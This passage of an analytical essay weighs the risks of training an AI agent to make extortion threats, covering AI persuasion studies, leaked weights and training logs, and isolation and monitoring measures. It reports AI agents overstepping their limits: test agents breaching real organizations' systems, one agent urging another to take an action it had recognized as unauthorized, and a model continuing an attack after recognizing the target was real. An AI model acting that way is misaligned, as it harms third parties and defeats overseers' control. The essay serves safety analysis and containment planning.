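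The uplift could be greater when the victim is also an AI agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts AI-assisted threats against both people and the AI systems acting for them, for example by hacking a system to limit its resources. It warns that extortion could become cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect if AI gets better at attacking computers and defence does not improve as much. A threat-maker leaked today might therefore become more useful to criminals as companies let agents control more money.

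### How persuasive ordinary models already are

General models already persuade people very well in writing, which limits how much training could improve the wording of a threat. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including elite debaters and professional fundraisers. The researchers gave the models strategy instructions but didn't train them for the task.

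In one experiment, participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation. Human debaters, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p.

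Much of the advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. The models wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Models limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

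This last result suggests that victims may find it hard to spot a bluff about what an extorter knows. But whether a threat works depends on fear and on whether the victim believes the extorter will act, and a long list of facts may not increase either. The participants risked at most £1, and nobody threatened them. Hackenburg and colleagues say experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

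The models' effect on attitudes also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again, typically ten months later. A later decline would do little to help someone with 48 hours to pay a ransom.

It is less clear how much a threat-maker would gain by adapting its words to each victim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that one earlier study found messages tailored to a person's psychology significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. Neither study tested threats. An extorter who has read a company's private files may also gain more from knowing what the company fears than from matching the tone to its director's personality.

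### Credible threats and stolen models

Extorters also have to convince victims that paying will help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. A thief who has copied the data has a harder time making a credible promise, however well he words it, because the victim can't check that he has deleted every copy.

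If a threat-making model's weights leaked to the public, criminals who used it might make more credible threats. Anyone could test how reliably the model carried out threats and kept promises, and a criminal could cite the results. Victims would still have reason to doubt him, because he could overrule the model. Defenders could use the same tests to learn when the model backs down.

Stolen weights would also be harder to shut off than an account. Anthropic can ban criminals it finds using Claude, but a ban doesn't always stop what they built. Anthropic describes a customer who used Claude to help design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system ran on local models, so banning the customer didn't stop it. Similarly, nobody could withdraw a leaked threat-making model from criminals who ran it on their own computers, though the same is true of public models.

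According to Anthropic, the criminal who sought up to $2.5 million later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated aim of reaching an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. A developer who trains a threat-making agent should still expect similar attempts if outsiders learn that it exists.

The training logs, like the weights, would be worth stealing. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly because transcripts labelled with their outcomes could help someone train a persuasive model. Co-training would produce thousands of threats labelled with whether the target paid. If a developer deleted the threat-maker but left the logs unprotected, a thief could use the logs to train a replacement.

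### Breaches during testing

A threat-making agent could also harm outsiders even if nobody stole it, if it reached real people or systems during training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability got into Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

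OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team had noticed some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July didn't recognise its significance. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to the discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

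Agents that were supposed to work separately had also found ways to communicate. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent hesitated over an action it recognized as unauthorized, and another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. A group of threat-makers could be more dangerous, because each would have practised making other agents do things they had refused to do. The developer should keep the copies apart and ensure that they can communicate with any AI system monitoring them only through the transcripts it reads.

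After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the access.

Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that the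 three incidents don't establish that newer models are safer, because they aren't a controlled comparison.

### Keeping a threat-maker isolated

The advice to tell a threat-maker that threats are allowed and that nobody will be hurt is sound only while the threat-maker is isolated, and these breaches show that isolation can fail. If a real person's messages reached the threat-maker by mistake, it might treat that person as another simulated target and its threats as permitted. Its instructions should also tell it to stop if anything suggests that the other party is real, and the developer should test whether it does. But the developer can't rely on that instruction, since Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognized a real system.

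However, a game of threats is easier to isolate than a test of hacking. The players only need to exchange text, and a program can represent the harm as a number. The threat-maker doesn't need internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. Without those, a model that keeps the hacking skills of the general model it was trained from has much less opportunity to use them. The hazard increases if the developer makes the training more realistic by having the agents operate a company's software, and it would increase further if the developer tested the threat-maker on a live system, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

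After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It is also creating more isolated test environments, tightening access to weights and spending more on monitoring. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run. For a threat-making agent, that security would have to cover any outside company that builds or hosts the game, because a developer can secure its own computers and still misunderstand how a contractor's are set up.

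Occasional checks of the transcripts wouldn't be enough. The three incidents at Anthropic involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. A developer would need automatic checks on every run in real time, and a separate alarm for any outside connection in case a monitor failed to recognize a threat to a real person.
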